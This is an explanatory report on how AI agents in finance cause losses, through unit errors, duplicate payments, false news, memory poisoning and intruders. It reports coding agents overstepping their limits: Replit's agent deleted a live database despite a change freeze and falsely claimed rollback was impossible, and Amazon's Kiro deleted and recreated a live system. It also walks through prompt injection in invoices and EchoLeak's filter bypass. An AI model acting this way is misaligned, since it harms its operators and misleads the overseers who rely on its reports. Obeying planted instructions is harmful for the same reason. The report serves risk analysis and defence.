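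An agent can pay the wrong amount because it confuses units or misplaces a decimal point. Suppose an invoice lists amounts in pence and the payment tool expects pounds. If the agent copies the number unchanged, a bill for £18,400 becomes a payment of £1.84 million. A limit of £25,000 per payment would block that payment, but it would not block the £18,400 payment that the same error produces from a bill for £184. Requiring each payment to match its purchase order would catch both errors.

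The agent must also fill in the payment tool's fields. If an invoice leaves out the account number, a language model may invent a plausible one. The payment fails if no such account exists, but it may go through if the number belongs to someone else. The agent can make this error only if it is allowed to enter account numbers as free text, rather than just choose a supplier from the list on file.

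An agent can make payments based on a balance that has changed since it last checked. Suppose the agent finds £200,000 in an account at 9 a.m., another team moves out £150,000 at noon, and the agent then releases payments of £100,000, leaving the account £50,000 overdrawn. The agent could do this because it had permission to spend against the 9 a.m. figure and the payment system did not check the balance again at release.

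In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which controlled real money, got its balance wrong. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built it days earlier, funded it with $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes", according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026). After a crash, Pash restarted the agent. SolanaFloor reports that it still had its long-term notes but had lost the record of its wallet balance, which included about 52 million units of a cryptocurrency token.

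A stranger online then asked the agent for about $320. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) explains that the agent bought roughly $300 worth of the token to give away, checked its balance only after the purchase, and sent all 52 million. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* instead describes a thousandfold error in a transfer intended to be about 52,439 tokens. Estimates of the gift's value range from $250,000 to $450,000, though the recipient reportedly could sell the tokens for only about $40,000. Either way, the agent had permission to send everything in the wallet to a stranger in one transfer. This was one person's experiment, with none of the controls a bank would normally have.

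Even a correct payment causes a loss if the agent makes it twice. Suppose the payment tool sends a contractor £18,400, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent receives an error message and tries again, and the contractor gets £36,800 in total. The agent can do this because its permissions allow it to create a second payment for an invoice it has already paid.

Programmers commonly prevent such duplicates by attaching a unique reference to each payment, so that the payment system recognises a repeated request and ignores it. An agent can bypass this safeguard if it generates a new reference for the second attempt or switches to a different payment tool. In ToolPrivBench, the simulated test of tool choice, models often switched tools after a temporary error. Retrying was the right response there, but retrying a payment is safe only if the system can recognise the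 repeat.

Once the wrong payment is in the ledger, other systems use it as if it were correct. The consultancy Deloitte describes how one agent's false output can become another's input. In its hypothetical example, an agent that checks customers' identities learns a false rule, which then influences the agents that look for money laundering. Deloitte also warns that agents may duplicate or omit work when one misinterprets another's actions. An agent needs only permission to write to a shared record to pass an error to another agent that uses that record.

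### How small error rates add up

If an agent has the same chance p of making an error at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error in n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Here 1 − p is the chance of getting one step right, and (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance of getting all n steps right. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance of at least one error. With p = 0.1%, that chance is about 2% for 20 steps, 18% for 200 and 63% for 1,000. These values of p and n are illustrative, but at 0.1% per step, about 50 steps per payment would be enough for the earlier payment agent to send 5% of payments to the wrong supplier.

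The 18% chance of an error is higher than the chance of a loss, because some errors affect only a search that the agent later repeats, and the model may correct others itself. Checks reduce the chance of a loss further. If the ledger catches 90% of errors as they occur, the chance of an uncaught error at each step falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the chance of at least one in 200 steps falls from 18% to about 2%.

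That calculation assumes the check does not repeat the agent's mistake. A second agent that runs on the same model and reads the same misleading invoice may well approve the wrong amount for the same reason. Comparing the payment with a purchase order that someone else entered is a better check because the order is less likely to contain the same error.

The steps are also not independent. If the model misreads a supplier's name at step 3, it may use the wrong name in every later step. As an extreme case, suppose all 200 steps rely on one assumption that has a 0.1% chance of being false. The chance of any error in a run is then only 0.1%, but when the assumption is false, all 200 steps are wrong.

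Over 1,000 runs, both cases produce an average of 200 wrong steps. Independent errors are spread over about 180 runs, while errors from the shared assumption fall in an average of one run. A bank that tested the agent on 100 runs would almost certainly see some of the independent errors but have about a 90% chance of missing the shared one. A pilot without errors is therefore weak evidence that the agent has no rare fault that repeats, and a limit on what the agent can do in one run is more useful against such a fault.

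### Knight Capital, August 2012

A repeated software fault, unrelated to AI, cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The loss shows how much damage an automated system can do in a financial market when no working limit stops its errors from reaching the exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the fault in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

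Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders for the exchanges. In late July, Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on the servers. It also reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

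A technician failed to copy the new code to one server, and Knight did not have a second technician check the work. When orders with the reused setting reached that server, they started Power Peg. This old function originally counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg, so the function no longer stopped when the order was filled.

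In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. The eventual loss was about 7% of the combined value of those positions, but they were so large that it came to roughly $10 million for every minute the fault ran.

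Knight's router had, in effect, permission to trade without limit. The account in which the unwanted positions built up had a gross limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked that limit to any control that could block orders. The router also had no adequate check comparing the orders it sent with those it received, although another part of Knight's system had detected that the customer orders were filled.

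Human monitoring did not make up for this. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not review such messages. Senior staff noticed the positions growing at the open, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. While trying to fix the problem, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

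Knight had a warning ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. A firm that responds to an agent's mistake by correcting the prompt but leaving the agent's permissions unchanged would be making the same choice.

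Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under a rule that requires brokers to control risk before orders reach the market (SEC, 2013).

### Coding agents with access to live systems

AI agents have caused similar damage in software development. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit when the agent deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and SaaStr, the software business community he founded, says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters.

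According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. It then falsely told Lemkin that rollback was impossible, but he recovered the data. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had panicked. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can generate a plausible but inaccurate account of its behaviour.

The application used the same database for testing and live use, so an agent with permission to change test data could also delete live data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the records were real but the application was a demonstration, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The damage was therefore modest, but a bank's customer database could be vulnerable in the same way.

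Replit responded by separating the test and live databases. It says its agent can now inspect live data for most applications through a read-only copy. This protects the data even if the model does not follow instructions, as happened earlier despite eleven warnings.

The second incident occurred at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025. Engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. According to the same report, as recounted in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Amazon's AI tools had operator-level permissions and no second person had to review their changes.

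Amazon rejected much of this. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual change. It said the interruption affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second outage entirely false.

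Amazon and the newspaper disagree about whether AI was to blame, but in both accounts access was too broad. After the outage, Amazon added mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

An agent with open internet access can reach people outside the organisation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents with that access took unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, although the institute found no resulting harm.

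### Agents in customers' bank and brokerage accounts

Some recent concern in finance is about agents that customers use to access their bank accounts. In October 2026, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that major US banks had detected outside agents in customers' accounts. Customers had usually given the agents their usernames and passwords, which most banks forbid. Some agents appeared to take actions the customers had not asked for.

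This report relies on unnamed sources and does not give the number of incidents or the total loss. Many of the banks could not tell whether a customer had directed a particular action, so some apparent errors may have been ordinary requests. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms".

An agent that has the customer's password can move money even if it only needs to check a balance. Several banks have restricted outside agents, and Mills reports that most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it.

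Finder reports that Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull introduced AI trading agents for retail customers in 2026. It reviewed their disclosures and found that every platform places the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The US scheme that protects customers when a brokerage fails does not cover an unwanted trade by an agent at a solvent firm. Robinhood keeps the agent in a separate account that the customer funds, which limits how much of the customer's money a mistake can affect. The customer chooses how much to put in and bears the loss, so the broker has less financial reason to keep the amount small.

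The FSB's June draft describes banks as more cautious about using AI in front-office functions that make core financial decisions than in operations and risk management. That caution may be one reason the public examples come from coding tools and personal accounts. Those examples are therefore weak evidence of how often a bank's own agent would make a costly mistake.

### Whether people would make the same mistakes

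Amazon's argument that a manual change could have caused the same outage applies to finance too. People misread instructions, misplace decimal points and pay invoices twice. Citigroup's staff have made very large transfers by mistake, and at Knight a technician missed a server and colleagues then made the problem worse. If the fault lies in the access, critics can reasonably ask why AI agents need separate treatment.

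Speed is only a partly convincing answer, because it does not by itself increase the total amount misdirected for the same volume of work. The payments agent in the earlier worked example misdirected £720,000 in 240 minutes. A clerk with the same error rate who worked at a sixtieth of its speed would misdirect £12,000 in that time, but the bank would need 60 such clerks to do the agent's work, and together they would also misdirect £720,000.

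Clerks and agents differ more in how their errors are related. If one clerk starts confusing two suppliers, the other 59 probably will not, and a colleague may notice, but a model that starts confusing them may do so in every payment and every copy of the agent. Clerks can also share a mistake, for instance by all following the same faulty instructions. On the other hand, an agent does not get tired, and the bank can correct it once for all future payments. We cannot tell from the incidents above whether people or agents would make fewer errors, because none of them provides a comparison on the same task.

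The objection also depends on people having the same access as agents, and in banks they often do not. Banks usually have one person prepare a payment and another release it, so an agent that does both has more access than the clerk it replaces, even if it makes no more mistakes. A bank that fully accepts the comparison with people would therefore have to separate these tasks for its agents too.

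## False data that an agent acts on

A false price, headline, vendor file or stored record can lead an AI agent to make a bad trade or loan. Unlike prompt injection, the false data doesn't give the agent any instructions. If a firm has told its agent to trade on news, a false report of a chief executive's arrest can change a trade, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions will probably let the report through.

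A trading agent may need access to a news feed to do its job, but permission to commit most of an account based on one unconfirmed story may be excessive.

### From a false fact to a trade or a loan

In a hypothetical example, a fund allows its agent to buy up to £100,000 of any share that looks cheap. A price feed drops a digit, and a £50 share appears at £5. The agent orders 18,000 shares at an apparent cost of £90,000, but at the real price they cost £900,000. Checking the price against a second feed or the previous day's closing price would expose the error before the order went out. The £100,000 limit would stop the order only if the system enforcing it had the correct price. If that system also used £5, it would value the order at £90,000 and let it through.

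False data can also come from an honest supplier. Suppose a lender's agent approves personal loans of up to £15,000 after looking up each applicant's monthly income in a vendor's file. One night the vendor puts annual incomes in the monthly column, so someone who earns £24,000 a year appears to earn that much every month. The agent approves nearly everyone. A check on the file's average income would catch the error, because the average would have risen twelvefold overnight. If the lender had no such check, a rule that staff must review any lending above £300,000 a day would stop the agent after 20 loans of £15,000. Without either control, the lender might not notice until borrowers began to miss payments months later.

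False data can affect an agent's decisions for longer if the agent saves it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional case that starts with an altered headline about an upgrade for the chipmaker Nvidia. The agent reads the headline on day 1 and saves a note that the company's prospects are good. It relies on that note when it orders 2,000 shares on day 3 and another 1,000 on day 5. The position loses money, and a review begins on day 9.

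A check against the original news source on day 1 would have prevented both orders, because the source carried no such headline. Once the agent had saved its note, deleting the headline from the feed would not have helped. A limit of 2,000 shares would have blocked the second order but not the first. An attacker can cause the same kind of error deliberately through memory poisoning, which means planting false records in the data an agent stores and later treats as true.

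### A month of trading on false data

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of false data in a backtest, which replays past market data as if it were live. Each agent started with $5,000 and traded about 100 US stocks from the NASDAQ-100 index over October 2025. A "free-form" agent chose its own tools and steps, while a "fixed-sequence" agent always moved from analysis to decision to order. Yan and colleagues introduced one kind of false data at a time and changed nothing else.

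Each arrow in the table runs from the result with clean data to the result with false data. Peak concentration is the largest share of the portfolio that the agent held in one stock.

| False data | Free-form: return | Free-form: peak concentration | Fixed-sequence: return | Fixed-sequence: peak concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 11.59% → 5.26% | 80% → 77% | 5.83% (no matching clean run) | 19% (no matching clean run) |
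| False trades in memory | 7.81% → 1.88% | 39% → 43% | 0.99% → −0.17% | 16% → 15% |
| Altered account state | 7.81% → 9.83% | 39% → 63% | 0.91% → −61.02% | 19% → 100% |

For the fake-news test, the researchers replaced news and social media posts about selected companies with invented crises and breakthroughs but kept the real prices. The free-form agent did worse with this news than with no added news (5.26% against 7.81%), and at one point it held 77% of its portfolio in a single stock. The fixed-sequence agent never held more than 19% in one stock. If that stock had fallen by 30%, a portfolio with 77% in it would have lost about 23% of its value, and one with 19% in it about 6%.

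This suggests that an agent's structure can limit the damage from false news. The fake stories still influenced the fixed-sequence agent's decisions, but the fixed sequence kept any one story from leading to a very large bet. However, the free-form agent's peak concentration was slightly higher with genuine news, so the fake stories did not cause that concentration. The fixed-sequence agent also had only 27% of its money invested on average. A free-form agent with a cap on each holding might have been just as safe.

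Yan and colleagues also put a compromised MCP server between the free-form agent and its price and social media tools. They published a log of this test but no table of returns. On 22 October the server returned prices of $200 for Microsoft and $100 for Apple, each about 60% too low, and the agent bought five Microsoft shares and nine Apple shares. The next day the server's prices recovered, and the agent sold everything. On 24 October the agent's report still listed the nine Apple shares it had sold.

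In a live market, a broker would have used the real prices, so the two orders would have cost about $4,800. The agent had only about $2,640. A price from outside the compromised server would have revealed the problem before the agent placed either order. Checking the prices against the social media posts would not have helped, because the server had falsified both.

The memory poisoning test added invented trades to the file where each agent kept its positions. The entries had realistic times and prices, and the agents treated them as their own past trades. Both agents' returns fell, but their peak concentration hardly changed. A position limit would therefore probably have missed the problem, but a daily comparison with the broker's records would have caught it.

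The largest loss came from altered account state, in which the agent was given false holdings data while the true record stayed intact. The data showed that the free-form agent held none of one stock, however much it bought, so it kept buying. Its return rose because the stock's price rose, but it ended up with far more in one company than intended.

The fixed-sequence agent kept selling because its data showed a holding that never shrank. The simulation allowed short selling, and as the market rose, the agent sold more and more shares it did not own until it had lost 61% of its money. On average, its positions were worth more than six times its capital. The fixed steps gave no protection because they relied on the false balance. A limit on short positions, checked against the true record, would have stopped the selling early.

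One short backtest is not enough to tell which design is safer. It covers a single month in which the market rose, and the paper gives only one return for each condition. The fixed-sequence agent earned just under 1% with clean data in the other tests but 5.83% with fake news, so chance probably had a large effect. The backtest also left out trading fees and the effect of an agent's orders on prices. Fees could change the ranking because the free-form agent sometimes traded heavily. In a separate test with altered instructions, it made 391 trades instead of 47.

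### One fabricated headline

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested a weaker attacker, who can only post in public. The agent, which ran on the small model GPT-4o-mini, read price data and news about one of 15 US stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. The test covered about 10,000 decisions, and an attack counted as a success if it changed the action or the number of shares. In 150 reruns without an attack, the agent's decision never changed, so random variation does not explain the results.

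False information changed the decision in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for planted instructions. Two false stories of about 30 words changed it every time on all 15 stocks. One reported a chief executive's arrest, and the other a finance chief's resignation after admitting to inflated revenue. In a smaller test on three stocks, adding up to 240 ordinary headlines did not weaken the attack.

The agent responded to signs of credibility more than to the claim itself. When Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the urgent wording from the arrest story, its success rate fell from 100% to 0%, though they tested this on only one stock. Real breaking news also has both features, so a filter that judges only the text would struggle to block the false story without blocking real ones.

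The agent did check which company a story was about. Stories that named a different company changed only 7% of decisions.

Test results also depend on how researchers present the false story. In one condition, Wang and Saxena put it at the end of the news with a marker that called it adversarial. In the other, they blended it into the feed as an ordinary headline at the top. They used the 12 stories that had worked best against GPT-4o-mini:

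| Model | Decisions changed, story marked | Decisions changed, story blended in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

A bank that tested only marked stories might conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, but a real attacker would never add the marker. The marked and unmarked stories also appeared in different positions, so the marker may not explain the whole difference.

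Wang and Saxena chose mostly small, cheap models because a news trade has to be fast and a retail customer's agent has to be inexpensive. A larger reasoning model, GPT-5, changed its decision in 45% of runs on five strong attacks, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. Today's best models may resist these attacks better.

Dividing the work among several agents helped in some arrangements. In this part of the study, a single agent changed its decision in 75% of runs. When three analyst agents reported separately to another agent, which summarised their views for a trader, the rate fell to 9%. When the analysts debated among themselves first, the rate was 74%, because the debate made the false story look like a consensus. All the analysts read the same feed, so neither arrangement checked the story against an independent source.

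### When a changed decision costs money

False data can change an agent's decisions without causing a loss. In a two-month backtest on six stocks, Wang and Saxena found that a single false story barely changed the final balance. A sustained campaign of false good news left the account $1,309 better off on average because the market was rising, while false bad news cost it $309. The agent had $20,000 to spend, including borrowed money, and each false good-news story led it to commit about $16,000. Market movements then determined whether the trades the attacker had prompted made or lost money.

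Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedTrader*, also found that false news can change an agent's decisions without much reducing its return. They replayed 60 days of Bitcoin trading from March and April 2023 and each day added news with subtle alterations, such as a different figure or cause. Their system learned from the agent's reactions which alterations worked best. It changed 26.67% of decisions (16 of 60), but the agent's return fell only from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three other attack methods changed fewer decisions, and the return rose to between 40% and 53%.

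The test also favored the attacker. Planted items made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, and the attack altered the agent's own prompt, which someone posting false news could not do. When the agent had a summary of recent price history to compare with the news, the attack changed 18.33% of decisions.

Other attacks have cost more. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, studied an attack that used look-alike letters and hidden text to alter one day's headlines in ways human readers cannot see. According to Ren and colleagues, the attack lowered annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by up to 17.70. Software that standardises letters and removes hidden text could block this attack, but it could not block a false headline written in ordinary text.

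Correct numbers can mislead a model too. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park (2026) tested agents that set prices in a simulated market. They changed how numbers looked, reordered the list of competitors or added a sentence of commentary with no figures or instructions. The agents set different prices even though the underlying values were the same. Checking the source of the numbers would not reveal the problem, so a firm would also have to control how the data is presented to the model.

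By contrast, *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reports that a bad headline did not make its agents sell, and that they earned as much without headlines. This may be because those agents read real headlines, while the attacks above used stories that researchers had designed to change decisions. Real news is also often late. *Track or Follow?* (Feng, 2026) found that 72% of earnings news items appeared after the company's own filing.

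Feng also built a trading system in which the model assesses the news but ordinary code sets every position. A false story could still make the model's assessment wrong, but the code has a mathematically proven limit on how far any text can move a position.

### Many agents reading one feed

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Within three minutes, the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost an estimated $136 billion in value, as Wang and Saxena recount in *Fake News, Real Crashes*. The attack shows that one false post can briefly move a market, but it happened before AI agents existed. Wang and Saxena know of no estimate of how many automated systems read the post.

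Traders usually disagree about what a piece of news means, so someone who wants to sell can find a buyer. But agents that read the same feed through similar models may all try to sell at once. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) simulated how that might happen by giving three newer models a holding of 300 shares and an unsourced headline about a regulator's investigation of the company. The models sold in 77%, 100% and 100% of cases, and they nearly always sold the whole holding.

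The researchers then put agents with those responses into a simulated market for one share worth $100. Each agent made a decision every four minutes. Without agents, the false headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 agents based on the DeepSeek model, a fall of at least 5% occurred in 2% of runs, rising to 92% with 200 agents and 100% with 300. With 400, the deepest fall averaged 9.6%, and the agents' owners lost 5.2% of their holdings.

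The crashes happened largely because all the agents sold within the same four minutes, faster than other traders could buy. When each agent instead acted on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 still caused one in 97%.

When agents in the simulation waited for a second source, the false headline again lowered the price by only 0.1%. But when this check failed for a random half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs still ended in a crash. Checking only the sender's name would probably not have caught the 2013 post, because it came from a real news agency's account. Hard limits and an automatic freeze on orders also reduced the simulated fall in price.

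A test that uses a famous hoax can mislead. Gemini sold in 28% of cases on the original wording of the 2013 post, and most of its other replies identified the hoax. When the researchers replaced Barack Obama's name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently recognised the original hoax, which would not help it with a new one. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, nearly always held its shares and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. But all three models sold every time on a fake company press release from 2000.

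Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents may not average out their mistakes. They use "non-corrective" for the part of an agent's trade that the gap between the market price and the true value does not explain. The variance of the average non-corrective trade is:

(1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance for one agent, N is the number of agents, and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them. If the agents are independent, ρ is 0, and 100 agents reduce the variance to 1% of σ². If ρ is 0.5, the variance never falls below half of σ², however many agents are added. Ross and colleagues measured a floor of about half in a test of seven models.

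Agreement among agents can also be useful. In a simulated market with accurate information, agents brought the price closer to the true value than random traders did. Every agent then received the same eight comments, with the false claim that the fair-value estimate was 25% to 30% too high. When agents made up the whole trading population, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of random traders. The comments also included instructions to trade on a lower estimate, so the test did not isolate the effect of false facts.

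Using models from several companies may not solve the problem. Ross and colleagues found that two models from the same company were not significantly more alike than two from different companies, though they compared only 21 pairs. In the simulation by Wang and Saxena, 200 agents split among three companies' models still caused a crash in 92% of runs.

Evidence from agents following current markets is less clear. Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 agents in groups of ten over seven US trading days in October 2026 for *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*. In two of four model families, agents in groups that could communicate came to hold far more stocks in common than agents in an isolated group. But seeing another agent's post did not detectably change an agent's trades that morning. The study was short and did not plant false news.

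The changed decisions were therefore measured in test agents, while the market crashes are projections from simulations. In June 2026, the FSB found little evidence that firms were using generative AI for fully autonomous trading, which makes such a crash less likely among institutions for now. Adoption is further along in retail trading, where the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. In a simulated market five times deeper than their original one, 1,500 agents, equal to about 1% of those accounts, were enough to cause a crash in every run. That comparison assumes that all 1,500 trade the same stock using the same model, and the number of accounts does not show how much money the agents control.

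## Intruders who use an agent's access

An agent misled by false data is still working for its owner, but an intruder uses the agent's access for their own purposes. In the earlier worked example, this raised the bank's loss from £3,000 a minute to £1.5 million. An intruder can gain control by hiding instructions in something the agent reads, stealing its access token, or breaking into a tool server or another supplier that the agent depends on.

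The bank's systems may not detect anything unusual, because the token is valid and the agent's permissions cover the request. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that an outsider misuses in this way.

### Instructions hidden in content

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but the training does not always work. Suppose a fraudster sends a bank an invoice that contains instructions in white text on a white background. A clerk would not see the instructions, but the bank's payment agent would read them with the rest of the invoice. If the agent follows them, the fraudster can use its tools without logging in to the bank's systems.

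The fraudster's control is indirect, because the model may refuse or misunderstand the instructions, and the fraudster sees no results unless the agent can send them out. But a payment made this way looks ordinary because it is made under the agent's own identity, during its usual run, and matches an invoice in the bank's files.

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security described a flaw of this kind, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. An attacker only had to email hidden instructions to an employee, who did not need to open the message. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents. It followed the instructions and put confidential details from the documents in the web address of an image. The employee's browser sent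 those details to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

Microsoft had a filter for planted instructions, but Aim's researchers got past it by writing the email as if to a human reader. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers were affected, so EchoLeak is evidence of a possible attack rather than an actual theft. The attack did not need permission to send email, because the data leaked when Copilot displayed its answer. A bank that calls an agent "read-only" therefore also has to check where the agent's answers can go.

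### Stolen access tokens

A thief who has the agent's token can send requests straight to the bank's systems, bypassing the model's safety training and any checks in the software around the model. A payment limit protects the bank against a stolen token only if the payment system itself enforces it. Suppose the software around the model asks staff to confirm payments above £5,000, but the payment system accepts up to £50,000 from anyone with the token. The thief can then send £50,000 without staff confirmation.

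When a thief uses an agent's stolen token, the logs attribute the requests to the agent. An unfamiliar network address or an odd hour may reveal the theft, and a bank can reject tokens sent from outside its own servers. An unusual order of requests is a weaker clue for an agent than for an ordinary script, because an agent plans its own steps and may legitimately do something new.

The thief normally loses access when the token expires or the bank cancels it. But if the token also lets its holder manage user accounts, the thief could create a new staff account and keep using it after the token stops working. Stopping the agent would then no longer end the period of harm, T in the loss formula.

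UK security tests suggest that an intruder might find such credentials at some financial firms. In the CBEST programme, testers imitate real attacks on important financial institutions. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic*, based on 13 of these assessments, lists weak identity controls and inadequate oversight of suppliers among the causes of recurring vulnerabilities. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that common weaknesses included overly permissive access and passwords stored in plain text. The tests did not focus on AI agents, but firms keep agents' tokens on the same kinds of system.

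### Compromised tool servers and suppliers

An intruder who controls a tool server can read every request that agents send it and return false results, as the compromised server in the *TradeTrap* test did with share prices. The intruder can also use any credentials the server holds for other systems, such as a ledger. The server still appears normal to the agent, and the ledger receives the intruder's requests from a server it is already set up to accept. If several agents share the server, the intruder can interfere with the work of all of them.

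An intruder who breaks into a software supplier can gain even wider reach, because the supplier may hold access tokens for many client firms. In August 2025, thieves exploited Drift, a website chat service owned by the US software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to their accounts with Salesforce, which stores customer records, so Drift held an access token for each of them. Salesloft later said that the intruders had entered its code repository between March and June before taking the tokens from Drift's cloud systems.

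Google's threat intelligence team reported that, from about 8 to 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to export large volumes of data from Salesforce accounts. They searched the data for passwords and more access keys. Google counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August.

The thieves gave Salesforce valid tokens belonging to an application that each customer had approved, so they did not have to trick Drift's chatbot or find a flaw in Salesforce. Many of the tokens could read existing records. A token that could only add new sales contacts would have given the thieves little to export.

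One victim, the network company Cloudflare, said the thieves had copied the text of its customer support cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in that text, replaced them, and reported no sign of misuse. Read access to ordinary messages can thus give an intruder credentials for other systems.

Most of the companies that published accounts of the theft, including Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, sold technology or security services. Such companies have banks as customers, so a bank that never used Drift could still have had messages in the stolen data.

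More than 40% of the cyber incidents that financial firms reported to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in 2025 involved a third-party provider, according to the FCA, as cited in the law firm briefing BCLP's *Cyber resilience in financial services*. The European finance industry group EFR (2026) lists dependence on third parties, prompt injection and unauthorised use of tools among the risks that make agents a distinct class.

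### Reading, drafting and executing under attack

The same intrusion has very different results depending on what the agent may do. The table compares three versions of the invented payment agent.

| Agent's access | Attacker hides instructions in an invoice | Attacker steals the token |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Can leak records if the agent's answers can reach outsiders | Can copy every record the token covers |
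| Read and draft payments | Can add false drafts, which staff may reject | Can also create drafts without deceiving the model |
| Read, draft and release payments | Can send money if the model obeys | Can send money up to the payment system's limits |

If an intruder uses the read-only agent, the bank loses no money at first. But the stolen records list the unpaid invoices, the amounts and the suppliers owed. A fraudster can use these details to write to the bank in a supplier's name and make a more convincing request for payment to a new account.

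With the drafting agent, the outcome depends on what the reviewer checks. A false draft might carry a known supplier's name and an ordinary amount, with only the account number changed. A reviewer who reads the agent's summary is relying on the model the attacker has deceived. Showing the reviewer the account number on file next to the one in the draft would expose the change, provided the agent cannot edit the file.

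The agent that releases payments leaves no such pause, and as in the earlier worked example, large sums can leave within seconds.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of agents that buy, sell and pay, uses a similar scale with four levels. An "advisory" agent only recommends. A "supervised" agent executes pre-approved types of transaction within strict limits. A "delegated" agent executes a broad range of transactions within a policy, with periodic human review. A "fully autonomous" agent has no human oversight of individual transactions. The survey concentrates on the last two levels, where it finds risks that supervised agents do not have.

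Mao and colleagues also trace 12 ways in which a failure in one part of the system can cause harm in another. For example, text that corrupts the model's reasoning can lead to an unauthorised transfer, then to a breach of financial rules. Their survey draws on 142 academic papers, technical documents and incident reports, mainly about blockchain and online payment systems. They describe some of the routes as more speculative because few sources demonstrate them directly. A bank's payment network may also differ from the systems they studied.

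### FinVault: attacks on simulated financial agents

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed public test of these attacks in finance. It used 31 simulated workplaces covering lending, insurance, securities, payments, anti-money-laundering work and risk management. Each had a database that the agent could change, along with permission checks, compliance rules and an audit log. An attack counted as successful if it triggered a forbidden outcome that the researchers could verify in the records of the agent's actions, so alarming text from the model did not necessarily count.

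The workplaces contained 107 vulnerabilities modelled on real regulatory violations. Compliance breaches made up 35% of them, fraudulent approvals 28%, bypassed permissions 18%, data leaks 12% and evasion of audits 7%. The researchers attacked each vulnerability with eight techniques, for a total of 856 attacks, and added 107 harmless requests to measure false alarms. The techniques included trying to override the agent's instructions, impersonating someone in authority, appealing to emotion, presenting a harmful request as hypothetical and building up to it over several messages.

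FinVault's attacks were user requests, so it mainly measures what a dishonest customer or employee could persuade an agent to do. It provides less evidence about instructions hidden in documents and none about stolen tokens.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Vulnerabilities opened by at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 81.3% |
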